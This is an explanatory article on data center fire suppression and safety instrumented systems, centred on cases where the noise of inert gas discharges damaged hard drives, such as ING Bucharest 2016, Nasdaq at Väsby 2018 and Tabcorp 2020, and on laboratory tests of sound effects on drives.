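# Fire suppression and safety instrumented systems as causes of damage to data center equipment

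## How data centers put out fires and how safety controllers work

An automatic protective system measures a condition such as smoke in a room or pressure in a tank, and acts on its own once the measurement passes a limit. The best-known such system in data centers puts out fires by flooding a room with gas or wetting it with sprinklers. Refineries and chemical plants have safety controllers that close valves and stop machinery before a vessel bursts. These systems prevent large losses but sometimes cause losses themselves. For example, the noise of escaping fire-extinguishing gas has disabled hard drives, and in 2017 intruders reprogrammed the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in an attack known as Triton.

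A compute hall is a room in a data center that holds servers, storage and network equipment. Fire standards for such rooms go back to a fire on July 2, 1959, which burned for more than five hours in a US Air Force computer room at the Pentagon. According to the Fire Buyer trade article *Inert gas data centre fire protection and hard disk drive damage*, the fire did an estimated $7 million of damage and led the US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) to draft NFPA 75, its standard for protecting computer equipment. A gas called halon later became the usual choice for computer rooms, until new production ended on January 1, 1994, because halon damages the ozone layer. Engineers call the gases that replaced it clean agents, because they extinguish fires without conducting electricity or leaving residue.

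Fires in data centers are rare. *Fight Data Center Fires Using Good Old H2O* (2018), from Uptime Institute, a firm that advises data center operators, reports a 2017 survey in which only 11% of respondents had ever had a fire. Every facility in the survey had fire suppression, with 54% relying on clean agents alone, 18% on water alone, and 28% on both. *Fixed Gaseous Fire Extinguishing Systems* (2020), guidance from Britain's Fire Industry Association (FIA), bases the case for suppression on the size of the potential loss rather than its likelihood, following the British code of practice for electronic installations.

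### From smoke to an extinguished fire

Failing electronics usually smolder before they burn, so a gas system starts with smoke detection. Ordinary detectors sit on the ceiling. Air-sampling detectors, which are more sensitive, suck room air through pipes with small holes and use a laser to measure how much smoke the air carries. PDC's *Fire suppression* describes one such installation, at the supercomputing center of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm.

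One detector does not normally release the gas on its own. NAVFAC's *Clean Agent Fire Extinguishing Systems* (2026), a guide specification for US military buildings, sets out the steps. The first detector to alarm signals the releasing panel, the fire control unit that reads the detectors and orders a discharge (the release of extinguishing gas into a room, whether or not there is a fire). The panel sounds an evacuation alarm in the hall, closes the doors and signals the building's main fire alarm. If a second detector confirms the smoke, the panel gives a separate pre-discharge warning, stops the ventilation, closes the dampers (flaps in the air ducts) and starts a countdown of at most 60 seconds. In a hall with air-sampling detection, rising smoke levels trigger these steps instead of the first and second detectors, and the lowest level only alerts staff.

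The countdown gives people time to leave and a little time to stop a false release. It also lets the dampers finish closing and the fans run down. Guidance on its length varies. FIA cites a British standard that limits it to 30 seconds unless everyone responsible agrees on more, and notes that security doors alone can delay a trained responder for longer than that in a large data center. AXA XL Risk Consulting's *Clean Agent Systems* (2020), an insurer's guideline, normally allows only 20 seconds, because a fire that burns longer may grow too large for the gas to put out.

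The link between the alarm and the fans is an interlock, a built-in connection that makes one event trigger another. Few people questioned it in the 1980s. *Guidance on Selection of Fire Protection Systems for Data Centers* (2025), published by Euralarm, the European trade association for fire and security firms, describes the old practice. The first detector stopped the air conditioning, smoke rose through the still air to a second detector, and the confirmed alarm released halon and cut the power. Modern servers overheat quickly without moving air, so many operators now want cooling to continue during a discharge. NFPA's standard for clean agents allows this unless forced ventilation would weaken the gas system or spread the fire.

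Engineers have tested whether moving air weakens a gas suppression system. *Effect of High Airflow and Aisle Containment on Clean Agent System Performance* (2023), published by the trade associations FSSA in the US and FIA in Britain, describes tests in a 206-cubic-meter mock server room with two rows of cabinets and two air handlers. The testers discharged gas into still air and into airflow of up to 60 air changes an hour. A run passed if the gas concentration became the same at every sampling point, or reached 95% of the target everywhere within two minutes of the end of the discharge. One arrangement with a single nozzle in the room failed in still air but passed at 18 air changes an hour. Another run failed when the testers kept the air moving during the discharge and shut it off at the end. The sponsors sell gas systems, and the room only recirculated its own air. The results make physical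 sense for such a room, because fans stir the gas into corners that a nozzle does not reach. Fans that bring in outside air, however, push the gas out of the room.

When the countdown ends, the gas enters fast, and the room needs an opening through which air can leave. Suppose that the gas mixes evenly and that each cubic meter entering pushes a cubic meter of the mixture out through a vent. The oxygen level then falls exponentially:

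O₂ = 20.9% × e^(−V)

where V is the volume of gas released, divided by the volume of the room. For a release of a third of the room's volume, the amount that Fire Buyer gives as typical for inert gas, the formula yields 15% oxygen, at the top of the range of 13–15% in the same article. Getting down to the 12.5% that Uptime Institute gives as the normal objective takes gas equal to about half the room's volume. At PDC the target is about 11%, or nearly two thirds of a room. In a perfectly sealed room even a third of a volume would raise the pressure by about 34 kilopascals, or 5 pounds per square inch, and PDC's engineers warn of broken doors, windows and walls. Automatic vents keep the rise below 1 pound per square inch. At PDC, pressure dampers open for the release and close again afterward to keep the gas in.

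After it is released, the gas has to stay in the room, usually for at least ten minutes. In most cases that is long enough for the fire to go out and for firefighters to arrive. If the power is still on, the fault that started the fire may still be producing heat, so Euralarm advises finding and removing the cause while the gas is still in the room. Firefighters then vent the room with a separate exhaust system, which under the NAVFAC specification they start by hand from outside.

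### Inert gas, halocarbon agents and water

An inert gas system floods a room with nitrogen, argon or a blend of the two to lower the oxygen level. Halocarbon clean agents are stored as liquids under pressure and put out fire mainly by absorbing heat. Sprinklers are the older alternative. Data centers tend to choose pre-action sprinklers, which keep water out of the pipes above the equipment until there are signs of a fire. Even then, water comes only from sprinkler heads where heat has melted a small plug.

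The storage pressures in the table come from Uptime Institute, and the gas discharge times come from FSSA and FIA. The entries on residue and on people come mostly from Euralarm and AXA XL Risk Consulting.

| | Inert gas | Halocarbon agent | Pre-action sprinklers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Gas at 200 or 300 bar | Liquid, under nitrogen at 25 or 40 bar | Water from the mains or a tank |
| Discharge time | 60 or 120 seconds | About 10 seconds | Until someone shuts off the water |
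| Residue | None | None from the agent; corrosive acid where a fire breaks it down | Wet equipment, perhaps days of drying |
| Risk to people | Too little oxygen | Effects on the heart at high concentrations; toxic hydrogen fluoride after contact with fire | Electric shock near live equipment |

Designers choose concentrations that people can survive long enough to walk out, so the risks in the bottom row concern mistakes, large fires and people who stay behind. According to AXA XL Risk Consulting, halocarbons broke down in some tests and formed enough hydrofluoric acid to etch glass. Inert gases do not break down, but too much can displace enough oxygen to kill people.

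Regulations sometimes limit the choice of suppression system. According to Fire Buyer, NFPA 75 requires sprinklers in a computer room if the building has them, and the owner may add a gas system. If the building has no sprinklers, the owner may choose water, gas or both. In Europe, regulation of fluorinated gases has pushed buyers toward inert gas, according to Mission Critical's *Data Center Fire Suppression*.

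Experts also disagree about whether water or gas is better. Uptime Institute recommends water for most data centers, arguing that electrical fires in compute halls tend to go out by themselves, that a sprinkler wets only the racks nearest the fire, and that gas floods the entire room however small the fire is. Euralarm prefers gas for rooms full of servers because sprinkler heads do not open while a component is only smoldering, cabinets shield a fire from falling water, and staff will probably have to cut the power before anyone can deal with the wet equipment. According to Mission Critical, a single head releases 30 to 36 gallons (114 to 136 liters) a minute. The choice depends largely on whether an operator can tolerate losing some racks to water. Euralarm concedes that the largest operators can, because they keep copies of their data and spare capacity at other sites, but a firm with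 one rented room cannot.

### Sound and the decibel scale

Gas that leaves a nozzle at high pressure is loud. Engineers measure the loudness as sound pressure level (SPL), the strength of a sound in decibels relative to 20 micropascals, which is roughly the faintest sound a young person can hear. The scale is logarithmic:

SPL = 20 × log₁₀(p / 20 µPa)

Here p is the root-mean-square pressure of the sound wave. Solving the formula for p gives about 6.3 pascals at 110 decibels and about 63 pascals at 130 decibels, since every increase of 20 decibels multiplies the pressure by ten.

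ORR Protection's *Fire Safety Systems Protecting Data Centers* puts the normal noise in a data center at 70 to 85 decibels. Fire alarms must be at least 15 decibels louder than the average background, but alarm and background together must not exceed 110. Engineers have measured more than 130 decibels at the nozzles of gas systems. The background and alarm figures are weighted to imitate the human ear, so the comparison with the nozzle figure is approximate. A sound of 130 decibels has a pressure of about 63 pascals, which is less than a thousandth of atmospheric pressure and about a hundredth of the steady rise that a vented room may undergo during a discharge. The steady rise doesn't harm hard drives but the sound can, so some sites, including PDC, fit silencers to their nozzles.

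### Safety instrumented systems

Industrial plants have a more formal tradition of automatic protection. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines a safety instrumented system (SIS) as one that uses electrical, electronic or programmable technology to detect and respond to hazardous events, so that the plant reaches or keeps a safe state. The SIS is separate from the computers that control normal operation, so that a fault in those computers does not also disable the protection.

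A safety instrumented system (SIS) has sensors, a logic solver and final elements. On a tank that could burst, for example, the sensor is a pressure transmitter. It sends readings to the logic solver, a specialized computer that compares them with a fixed limit. If the pressure exceeds the limit, the logic solver switches off the signal that holds a shutdown valve open, and a spring closes the valve. The valve is the final element, and the whole chain is one safety function. An automatic shutdown of this kind is called a trip. A power cut or a broken wire also stops the signal and closes the valve, an arrangement engineers call fail-safe.

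How reliable does the chain have to be? The answer comes from a risk analysis, which assigns each function one of four safety integrity levels (SIL). For functions that the plant needs no more than once a year, each level sets a range for the probability that the function fails when called on:

- SIL 1: between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100
- SIL 2: between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000
- SIL 3: between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000
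- SIL 4: between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000

If the pressure in a tank would exceed its limit once every ten years, a safety function that fails one time in 100 reduces the dangerous event to about once every 1,000 years. SIL 1 and SIL 2 are mostly enough for process plants because the plants combine several independent protections. Railway signaling needs SIL 4 because there is no other protection if it fails.

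One way to meet a demanding level is to install duplicate components. In some controllers, a second processor stands by and takes over if self-tests find a fault in the first. This keeps the plant running, but Lundteigen counts the pair as a single processor for safety purposes because only one is active at a time. In other controllers, two or more processors work on the same readings at once and vote. The designer has to choose how many votes it takes to shut the plant down. Requiring fewer votes makes the controller less likely to miss a real hazard but more likely to shut the plant down needlessly.

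### Two ways to fail

Any protective function can fail by acting when it should not, as in a false discharge or a needless trip, or by not acting when it should, as when a fire keeps burning because no gas was released. The table shows how voting trades one kind of failure against the other, assuming that units fail independently and that each has a 1% chance of signaling a danger that does not exist and a 1% chance of missing a real one.

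| Votes needed to act | Acts when it should not | Does not act when it should |
|---|---|---|
| One unit alone | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

If either of two units can act alone, the system fails to respond to a real danger only when both miss it, which is a hundred times rarer than with one unit. But either unit can also raise a false alarm, so false alarms nearly double. If both units must agree, false alarms become a hundred times rarer than with one unit, but missed dangers nearly double. Using three units and requiring any two to agree reduces both missed dangers and false alarms compared with a single unit. However, it requires more equipment and still misses three times as many real dangers as two units that can each act alone.

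Real units are less independent than those modeled in the table. Identical processors can share a design error, and FIA warns that in the fast-moving air of a data center, one minor event can set off several detectors at almost the same time. The second detector then adds less protection against false releases than calculated.

Safety systems in process plants are usually designed to err toward shutting down. A fail-safe valve, for example, closes on any loss of power. Lundteigen accepts that this causes more needless trips, because it puts safety ahead of production. The approach works best where stopping is safe. In a nuclear power plant, however, the cooling water has to keep flowing, and in an aircraft the safe course is to fly on to an airport. A compute hall has a somewhat similar problem, because stopping the fans can help keep extinguishing gas in the room but also lets the servers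 overheat.

Gas systems in compute halls, by contrast, wait for a second detector to trigger and a countdown to end before they release gas. False discharges still occur, and were three times as common as fires in Uptime Institute's 2017 survey. The institute's incident database held 15 accidental discharges of inert gas, two of which involved downtime. Many of the incidents in that database took place in support areas with no servers to damage. Refilling is expensive even when nothing breaks. In one case, the accidental loss of one 900-pound tank would have cost the owner almost $25,000.

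The three-to-one ratio alone does not show that gas is a bad choice, although Uptime Institute treats it as an argument against gas. Leaving aside the price of the system, gas that always worked would still be worth having if one unprotected fire cost more than three false discharges, and a bad fire can destroy the whole building. The argument against gas is stronger when the alternative is sprinklers, which also stop fires from spreading.

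Measures to prevent false discharges can weaken fire protection. Some operators switch the system to manual release, but FIA objects that someone may forget to switch it back, leaving an unoccupied hall without protection. FIA's guidance recommends a button that holds the countdown while people get out. AXA XL Risk Consulting, however, strongly discourages switches that delay a release, because better detectors have made them largely unnecessary. A false discharge also empties the cylinders, so unless the site has a connected reserve, it will have no gas for the next fire.

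### Releasing panels instead of an SIS

The standards that engineers use for compute halls suggest that most halls have releasing panels and interlocks rather than the process-industry kind of SIS. NAVFAC asks for a control unit that a testing laboratory has listed for releasing service, and for a system that follows NFPA's codes for fire alarms and clean agents. Neither NAVFAC's references nor the list of standards in Euralarm's guidance for data centers includes any SIS standards. Chemical plants are built to a different standard, IEC 61511 (American Institute of Chemical Engineers [AIChE], 2015). The title of the British edition, BSI's *Functional safety* (2017), includes the words "for the process industry sector".

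On an offshore oil platform, the system that detects a fire, releases the extinguishing agent, stops the fans and closes the dampers counts as a safety instrumented system (SIS), and Lundteigen uses it as a standard example. The equipment in a compute hall does much the same job with the same chain of detector, logic and valve, but it usually lacks a target for how often each function may fail, with a calculation at the design stage and regular checks against the target afterward. Responsibility may also be split. The NAVFAC specification allows a project to leave the interlock wiring for the fans, dampers and power supplies to a different contractor from the one who installs the gas system. A laboratory's listing is good evidence that a model of panel works, but it does not include an estimate of how often the fans in a particular hall will stop when there is no fire.

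## Hard drives lost to gas discharges in Bucharest in 2016 and near Stockholm in 2018

Two accidents are the best-known cases of an inert gas system disabling nearby computers. In September 2016, ING Bank's Romanian business lost card payments and online banking for about ten hours after a fire test in its main data center. In April 2018, an unplanned discharge at a DigiPlex data center in Väsby, outside Stockholm, halted stock exchanges in seven countries. Both companies had a backup site but took hours to bring it into service.

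### The ING Bank test

ING planned a test of the fire suppression system in the Bucharest data center for Saturday, September 10, 2016. The test included a real release of inert gas, a blend of nitrogen, argon and carbon dioxide.

At 1 p.m. the bank's data storage system began producing errors. Card payments, cash machines, online banking and the bank's website all failed. According to Posirca, a reporter for the Romanian outlet Business Review, the bank's text-message and email systems also failed, so it could not tell customers what was happening. Some shops, including the supermarket chain Lidl, had only ING's card terminals and could accept only cash. Romania Insider's *More than one million clients affected as ING Bank's system crashes* puts the bank's normal traffic at more than 200,000 card transactions a day, worth about €13.7 million.

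The bank said that online banking returned at 9:15 p.m. and that cards and cash machines worked again at 11 p.m., but Romania Insider reported that online banking returned at around 10 p.m.

That evening the bank's public statement mentioned only an "unforeseen technical situation" in the storage system. The next day Daniel Llano, its head of retail banking, said that flooding the hall with gas during a planned test had affected servers and storage more seriously than the bank expected, according to a translation in the trade publication DatacenterDynamics. iTnews' *Fire tests blow bank data centre offline* adds that the bank brought in 70 extra staff for the recovery.

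ING gave two reasons for needing ten hours to recover despite having a backup data center a couple of miles away. It had to start the systems at the backup site from cold, and it made an extra copy of its database before restoring service to be sure that the data were intact. The copy delayed the recovery but was a reasonable precaution, because a drive that fails while writing can leave damaged records. Llano conceded that the recovery took longer than in the bank's regular rehearsals.

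The bank confirmed that the gas release had damaged servers and storage. Most of the other well-known details come from Motherboard, a technology news site, which reported that the noise of the gas had destroyed dozens of hard drives by shaking their read and write heads off the data tracks. One of its unnamed sources said the main data center was compromised "for the most part". BBC News' *Fire drill knocks ING bank's data centre offline* reported that a bank spokeswoman could not confirm the noise explanation and said the diagnosis was still under way.

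The noise figure also came from an unnamed source, who told Motherboard that the sound was "as high as their equipment could monitor, over 130dB". The true level may have been higher than the equipment could measure. The source did not say where the meter stood, so the figure does not show how loud it was at the drives, where the noise could have been lower than at the nozzles.

Later reports described the incident with more certainty than the evidence supported. Engadget's *ING Bank's main data center was shut down by a loud noise* (2016) attributed the 130-decibel figure to the bank. Five years later, one trade report said the noise had damaged all the disk storage in the room, and another mistakenly placed the bank in Turkey.

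The more important disagreement is about the gas pressure. "The drill went as designed, but we had collateral damage," the bank's spokeswoman told Motherboard. People familiar with the system told the same reporter that the pressure had been higher than expected, which made the gas louder as it left the nozzles. Neither side gave a pressure reading. Both accounts could be true, since the spokeswoman may have meant only that the test followed its plan.

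Whether the pressure in Bucharest was too high matters to anyone with a similar system. If it was, the accident came from a fault in that installation, and a check could have prevented it. If the pressure was normal, a gas system that is working properly can destroy drives, and an inspection that looks only for faults will not reveal the danger. Which of these happened is unclear from the Bucharest evidence. However, a company in Sydney lost equipment in 2020 after a discharge in which the fire system had activated as designed, according to the building's operator, so excess pressure is probably not necessary for damage.

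### The unplanned discharge at Väsby

Nasdaq, the US exchange company, runs the stock exchanges of Copenhagen, Helsinki, Reykjavik, Riga, Stockholm, Tallinn and Vilnius. In 2018 the main trading systems for all seven ran on Nasdaq's own equipment in a module it rented from DigiPlex at Väsby. On Wednesday, April 18, the fire suppression system released inert gas into that module. The Register's *Noise from blast of gas destroys Digiplex data depot disk drives* (2018) describes a loud, high-pitched whistle whose vibrations destroyed disk drives and crashed the servers.

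Trading across the region stopped that morning and resumed shortly after 2 p.m., according to Pohjanpalo and Hoikkala in *Nasdaq Reviews Nordic Shutdown as Regulators Question Backups*. The halt also affected bonds, derivatives and commodities, including electricity. Nasdaq said it would cancel any trades from early in the day, and Sweden's National Debt Office put off a bond auction until Thursday. Prices elsewhere in Europe barely moved that day. A Danish head of equity trading said the halt would have had a "dramatically bigger" effect in a steep decline.

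Nasdaq then ran the markets from the backup site for longer than it had intended. On the day of the accident, Nasdaq (2018) notified its members that the matching engine for shares, the software that pairs buyers with sellers, would run from the backup site on Thursday. Members could still connect to it through Väsby, so at least some of the network equipment there was working. Nasdaq planned to return to Väsby on Monday, April 23. Nasdaq (2018) dropped that plan in another notice on the Friday before and didn't set a new date, although two of its clearing services were available at Väsby again.

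Replacing the servers was one obstacle to recovery. Nasdaq's Henrik Husman told the Finnish newspaper Helsingin Sanomat that the room held hundreds of servers and that there were not enough replacements in the whole of Sweden, according to Janita (2018), *Nasdaq operated stock exchanges in Europe halted by fire extinguisher sound*. The Register reports that Nasdaq had to import them. Some high-frequency trading, which depends on computers placed close to the exchange's own, could not resume on Thursday with other trading. High-frequency trading made up about a fifth of daily volume in Helsinki.

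Nobody has fully explained in public what triggered the release. Nasdaq blamed an "errant fire extinguisher system", and DigiPlex declined to comment on the day. Janita writes that a false fire alarm set off the gas. In a false alarm, the detectors respond to something other than a fire, and the panel releases the gas as designed. An errant extinguisher could also mean that a panel or valve released gas without any alarm. Better detectors would help prevent false alarms but not a fault in the panel or valve. Janita's article is weak evidence for a false alarm because it is a translated summary of another newspaper's report and wrongly describes the gas system as using an explosion to consume the oxygen. The accounts agree that the release was unintended, and none of them mentions a fire.

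Accounts also differ on when Nasdaq understood what had caused the damage. The Register says that investigators needed some days to connect the crashed drives with the noise, but Husman already blames sound in Janita's article, dated April 19. That may have been a correct guess made before a formal finding. The explanation came from the tenant whose equipment broke, and DigiPlex did not confirm it at the time.

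Finland's Financial Supervisory Authority said it would investigate why Nasdaq's backup site had taken so long to start and whether the company's preparations had been "as good as possible". It left open both a penalty and a finding that nobody could have foreseen the event. Nasdaq said it had to verify every system at the backup site before it opened the markets. ING's extra copy of its database served a similar purpose. Part of each outage was therefore the time the company needed before it could trust its backup, so the length of an outage is a poor guide to the number of broken drives.

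Väsby was also supposed to have quieter nozzles. The Register found "nozzles with silencers" in DigiPlex's description of the site and concluded that they did not appear to have worked. However, the description covers the site in general and gives no noise level, and the make of the drives is unknown. The silencers may have reduced the noise, but not enough. Operators still need to know how loud a discharge will be at the racks, even if the data sheet lists silencers.

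Sellers of quiet nozzles have used the accident in their marketing. An article on TheBigRedGuide, a fire industry site, recounts it to introduce a silencer from the Wagner Group, a German maker of gas systems. The article adds, citing media reports, that the discharge affected systems of two Scandinavian banks. This claim is plausible, but it does not come from Nasdaq or DigiPlex.

### Earlier cases and the drives that survived

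Gas systems protected computer rooms for decades before anyone publicly blamed their noise for broken drives. In a paper quoted by Motherboard, IBM engineers Brian Rawson and Kent Green suggest that modern drives are more sensitive than older ones because they hold more data on tracks that are closer together. A modern drive stops reading and writing if its head strays more than a millionth of an inch from the center of the track. In 2008 Brendan Gregg, an engineer at Sun Microsystems, recorded a video showing that even shouting at drives could disturb them.

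The earliest accidents are poorly documented. A University of Illinois lecture gives an undated example of human error in which a technician forgot to disable part of the fire alarm before testing a suppression system, and the noise damaged several disks, including those holding the backups. The lecture attributes the damage to the siren rather than the gas. In 2013, according to BBC News, French media reported that the government's accounting software had become unavailable after a fire protection system went off accidentally, with a loud noise.

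The best evidence about individual drives comes from Sydney in January 2014. On the 13th, customers of the data center company Global Switch began comparing their experiences on a mailing list for Australian network operators. One wrote that many people on the fourth floor had lost drives, and that the company had told them the gas was released in response to smoke from a piece of machinery. Lingohr (2014), in *Global switch Level 4 Hard disk's*, replied that his firm had been "hit hard" and mentioned an incident report from the operator.

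The next day an anonymous administrator published a fuller account. Sysadmin 4 lyfe (2014), in *How a fire suppression system caused more damage than it prevented*, does not name the site, but the date, the gas and the cause all fit. At about 7:44 p.m. on Sunday a bearing collapsed in a cooling unit, which overheated and burned out. The alarm released the gas. Firefighters judged the building safe, and the systems on the floor seemed unaffected. The administrator then found the following:

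| Equipment | Result |
|---|---|
| Server drives from one manufacturer | Nine lost, seven of them with the same part number |
| Main storage array, from another manufacturer | Interrupted connections, but no drives lost |
| Backup storage | One drive lost |
| Two pairs of firewalls | Both firewalls in each pair stopped; one of each pair recovered after a restart, and the other needed rebuilding |

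The administrator suspected the first manufacturer's drives. Seven failed drives shared a part number, which supports that suspicion, but the account omits how many such drives were in the hall and how close they were to the nozzles. If most of the server drives had that part number, most of the failed ones would too.

Walsh (2014), an engineer at the internet provider OntheNet, also described a similar pattern on the mailing list, in *Global switch Level 4 Hard disk's*. In a discharge Walsh recalled, customers nearest the alarm lost drives of a cheaper class, while two large storage arrays in the same spot lost none. Together, the two accounts suggest that the type of drive or its mounting matters as well as the distance. They do not show that large arrays are safe, since ING also lost storage systems.

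According to the administrator, some disks looked healthy in the management software but would not start, because the noise had corrupted their file systems or partition tables. A quick check after a discharge can therefore miss damage. The firewalls were in pairs so that one could take over from the other, but the same event stopped both. Duplicate equipment in the same room protects much less against noise than against a fault in one unit.

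Two more European cases were reported in 2016. DatacenterDynamics wrote that a discharge was "believed" to have knocked out a Glasgow City Council data center the year before. On December 15, 2016, three months after the ING test, a fire-extinguishing system went off by accident at a Global Connect site in Taastrup, Denmark. *DAMAGE IN DATA CENTER* (2016), a statement from Atea, an IT company with equipment there, confirms that the activation damaged mainly storage systems. By the next afternoon Atea had restored many of them, and its suppliers were analyzing others. Atea did not say whether noise was the cause. The pattern of damage is consistent with noise, but also with other causes.

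### Tabcorp in 2020

The main case since 2020 was again at a Global Switch data center in Sydney. At about 11:30 a.m. on Saturday, November 7, 2020, a major day of horse racing, the Australian betting company Tabcorp lost its customer services. Organizers had to delay or postpone race meetings.

Tabcorp changed its explanation several times. iTnews' *Tabcorp servers damaged after fire at third-party data centre* reports that the company first blamed a major power disruption and then a fire. In iTnews' *Global Switch says 'no fire' in Tabcorp data centre incident*, a Global Switch spokesperson said that power was unaffected and there had been no fire. According to the spokesperson, a piece of mechanical plant had malfunctioned, and the fire system had activated in one hall "in accordance with its design".

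According to iTnews' *Tabcorp's disks damaged by fire suppression system noise in November*, Tabcorp later found that a faulty bearing in an air conditioning unit had produced friction, heat and smoke, and that the smoke had led to the gas release. The noise of the discharge then "instantly and catastrophically damaged" its hardware. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for Bucharest or Väsby because the company that lost the equipment named noise as the cause after a formal review. However, Tabcorp was a party to the accident and had a reason to describe it as beyond its control.

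A similar accident had happened before the event that Tabcorp called "unprecedented". The administrator's account from 2014 describes an accident that began with a collapsed bearing in a cooling unit and ended with broken drives. The customers on the mailing list were in a building run by the same operator in the same city. Tabcorp may not have known about the earlier accident.

The scale of the damage is also in dispute. Global Switch spoke of "several servers and equipment" belonging to one customer. PubTIC, an Australian news site, summarizes a regulator's decision that put the number of affected servers at about 700. The figures may measure different things, since undamaged servers can stop working when the storage they share breaks. DatacenterDynamics reports that the betting service was down for more than 27 hours and that Tabcorp also lost data on internal systems. The regulator, the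 Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission, says the wagering system was down for about 36 hours.

In 2023 the commission fined Tabcorp A$1 million for failing to comply with two orders for information about its backup and recovery arrangements. According to the VGCCC (2023), the company's conduct had made it harder to understand the cause of the outage and to be confident that it would not recur. Outsiders are unlikely to learn much about accidents at less closely regulated companies if a regulator with legal powers had this much trouble.

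### Why the cases do not give a failure rate

The table lists the dated cases by trigger and by the person or company that blamed the noise.

| Case | What set off the gas | Who blamed the noise |
|---|---|---|
| France, 2013 | An accident | French media |
| Sydney, 2014 | Smoke from a cooling unit | Customers with broken drives |
| Glasgow, 2015 | Unclear | The trade press |
| Bucharest, 2016 | A planned test | Unnamed sources; the bank could not confirm it |
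| Taastrup, 2016 | An accident | Nobody in Atea's statement |
| Väsby, 2018 | An unintended release, by one account after a false alarm | A Nasdaq executive, in an interview |
| Sydney, 2020 | Smoke from a cooling unit | Tabcorp, after a review |

The seven cases in eight years include only accidents that became public, usually because customers noticed an outage. Others are known only within the trade. Kirn, who managed a data center for the Australian power company Powerlink, recalled in *Global switch Level 4 Hard disk's* (2014) that a colleague had described similar losses at a trade meeting in Brisbane the year before. An operator with good backups might lose a dozen drives, replace them and never tell anyone outside the firm.

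Discharges that do no harm are even less likely to become public. The failure rate is the number of discharges that damage drives divided by the number of all discharges into halls with running drives, and nobody publishes the second number. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 1,000 such discharges and 20 of them damaged drives, a rate of 2%. If half the harmful discharges but only 1% of the harmless ones became public, the public record would have 10 harmful cases and about 10 harmless ones, making the failure rate appear to be about 50%.

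Uptime Institute's database records downtime in two of 15 accidental inert gas discharges. This is closer to a proper count, but it does not give a rate of drive damage either, because operators choose what to report and downtime can have causes other than drive damage. In the Azure outage of September 2017, for example, an accidental release shut down the air handling (Fortune, 2017).

Even a complete count would combine rooms with very different risks. The risk depends on the drives, their distance from the nozzles and the loudness of the gas discharge, and for most of these accidents none of those details are public. To estimate the risk for a particular hall, an operator would need them for every discharge, including those after which all the drives kept working.

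## Laboratory tests of loud sound on hard drives

Laboratory tests can control conditions that are unknown in most of the accidents, and they confirm that sound alone can slow or stop a hard drive. They do not give a single safe sound level. In one set of 14 drives, some slowed at 85 decibels in part of the sound spectrum, while another kept more than half its speed at 125 decibels. Most of the tests measured speed rather than lasting damage, so they are more useful for explaining outages than broken drives.

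### How a drive keeps its head on a track

A hard drive stores data as magnetic marks along circular tracks on spinning disks called platters. An arm swings a read/write head across each platter, and the head floats about 10 nanometers above the surface on a film of gas.

The drive steers the head mainly by feedback. It reads position marks on the platter to measure how far the head is from the center of the track, and a motor moves the arm to reduce the error. Many drives also have a shock sensor, which detects movement of the whole drive and lets the controller correct the arm's position before the head strays far. If the movement is violent, as when a laptop falls, the drive parks the head away from the data.

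*Blue Note* (Bolton, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a track 50 nanometers wide. The head can be off by 5 nanometers (10% of the track's width) when it writes and by 7.5 nanometers (15%) when it reads. The limit for writing is stricter because a head that writes in the wrong place can destroy data on the neighboring track, so the drive suspends writing until the head is back in position. If the head reads from the wrong place, the drive can detect and discard the bad data, then try again.

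Sound shakes the case, the platters and the arm with a force proportional to its pressure. If the parts move in proportion to that force, the gap between the two limits is easy to convert into decibels:

20 × log₁₀(7.5 / 5) ≈ 3.5 dB

By this calculation, a drive that stops writing at 115 decibels should keep reading until the sound reaches about 118.5 decibels. Real drives are less consistent, but Bolton and colleagues found that writing generally failed at lower sound levels than reading.

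### How vibration becomes delay, error or damage

Delay comes first. A platter that turns 7,200 times a minute takes 8.3 milliseconds for each turn. If the head is off the track when the right spot passes underneath, the drive has to wait a full turn for another attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that every attempt fails with the same probability p, whatever happened on the one before. The average extra wait is then:

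extra wait = 8.3 ms × p / (1 − p)

| Share of attempts that fail | Average extra wait |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 milliseconds |
| 50% | 8.3 milliseconds |
| 90% | 75 milliseconds |
| 99% | 825 milliseconds |

As sound gets louder, the wait for a drive to respond grows slowly at first and then very fast, so a small increase in loudness can make a slow drive unusable. In one test by Bolton and colleagues, a drive was still writing at reduced speed at 115.3 decibels but had stopped writing at 117.2 decibels.

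If the head stays off the track, errors follow. *Leise Löschung* (2022), a white paper from Siemens, a German engineering company that sells fire suppression systems, describes how these errors can affect a whole storage system. The drive discards what it reads because its error-correcting codes can no longer repair the data, and it eventually shuts down. Storage systems usually spread data over several drives so that they can tolerate the loss of one. An array copes with one missing drive after a few seconds, but it becomes unpredictable when several drives slow down or stop together. A gas discharge can disturb every drive in the hall at once.

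The operating system can make the problem worse. It sets a timer for each request to a drive, and Bolton and colleagues found that long interruptions made these timers expire, after which the computer tried to reset the drive. Some drives remained unresponsive after the sound stopped, until the researchers restarted the computer or disconnected the drive. A drive that does not respond after a discharge is therefore not necessarily broken, which fits the reports from Sydney in 2014 of equipment that recovered after a restart.

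Loud sound can also cause data loss when the drive itself survives. In *Acoustic Denial of Service Attacks on HDDs*, Shahrad, Mosenia and colleagues (2017) exposed a security video recorder to sound, and the recorder permanently lost some footage. They think the cameras kept sending pictures while the drive could not write, until the recorder's memory overflowed. A database has safeguards that a cheap video recorder lacks, but any system that buffers data for a stalled drive will eventually run out of space.

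In the worst case, the head hits the platter, known as a head crash. The collision scrapes off particles that cause more collisions, and over time the platters wear away and the drive fails permanently.

### Siemens' tests of pressure, temperature and noise

A gas discharge changes several conditions in a room at once, so noise was only one possible cause of the damage. Siemens tested pressure first. Its engineers connected drives from four manufacturers to a test rig and recorded their transfer rates, access times and internal health data while the pressure rose. The drives showed no ill effects from a rise of 170 millibars, or when the pressure changed by as much as 30 millibars a second. A discharge in a room with normal vents raises the pressure by only 1 to 3 millibars, and designers of some rooms allow a rise of up to 1 pound per square inch (about 69 millibars).

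Siemens rejected temperature as a cause of damage mostly by reasoning. The gas cools the room by only a few degrees for a few minutes, and the drive's heavy housing evens out the change. Moisture condenses on the gas pipes but not on the equipment. Siemens also found no sign of harm from cold or condensation in its own tests or in discussions with others in the industry.

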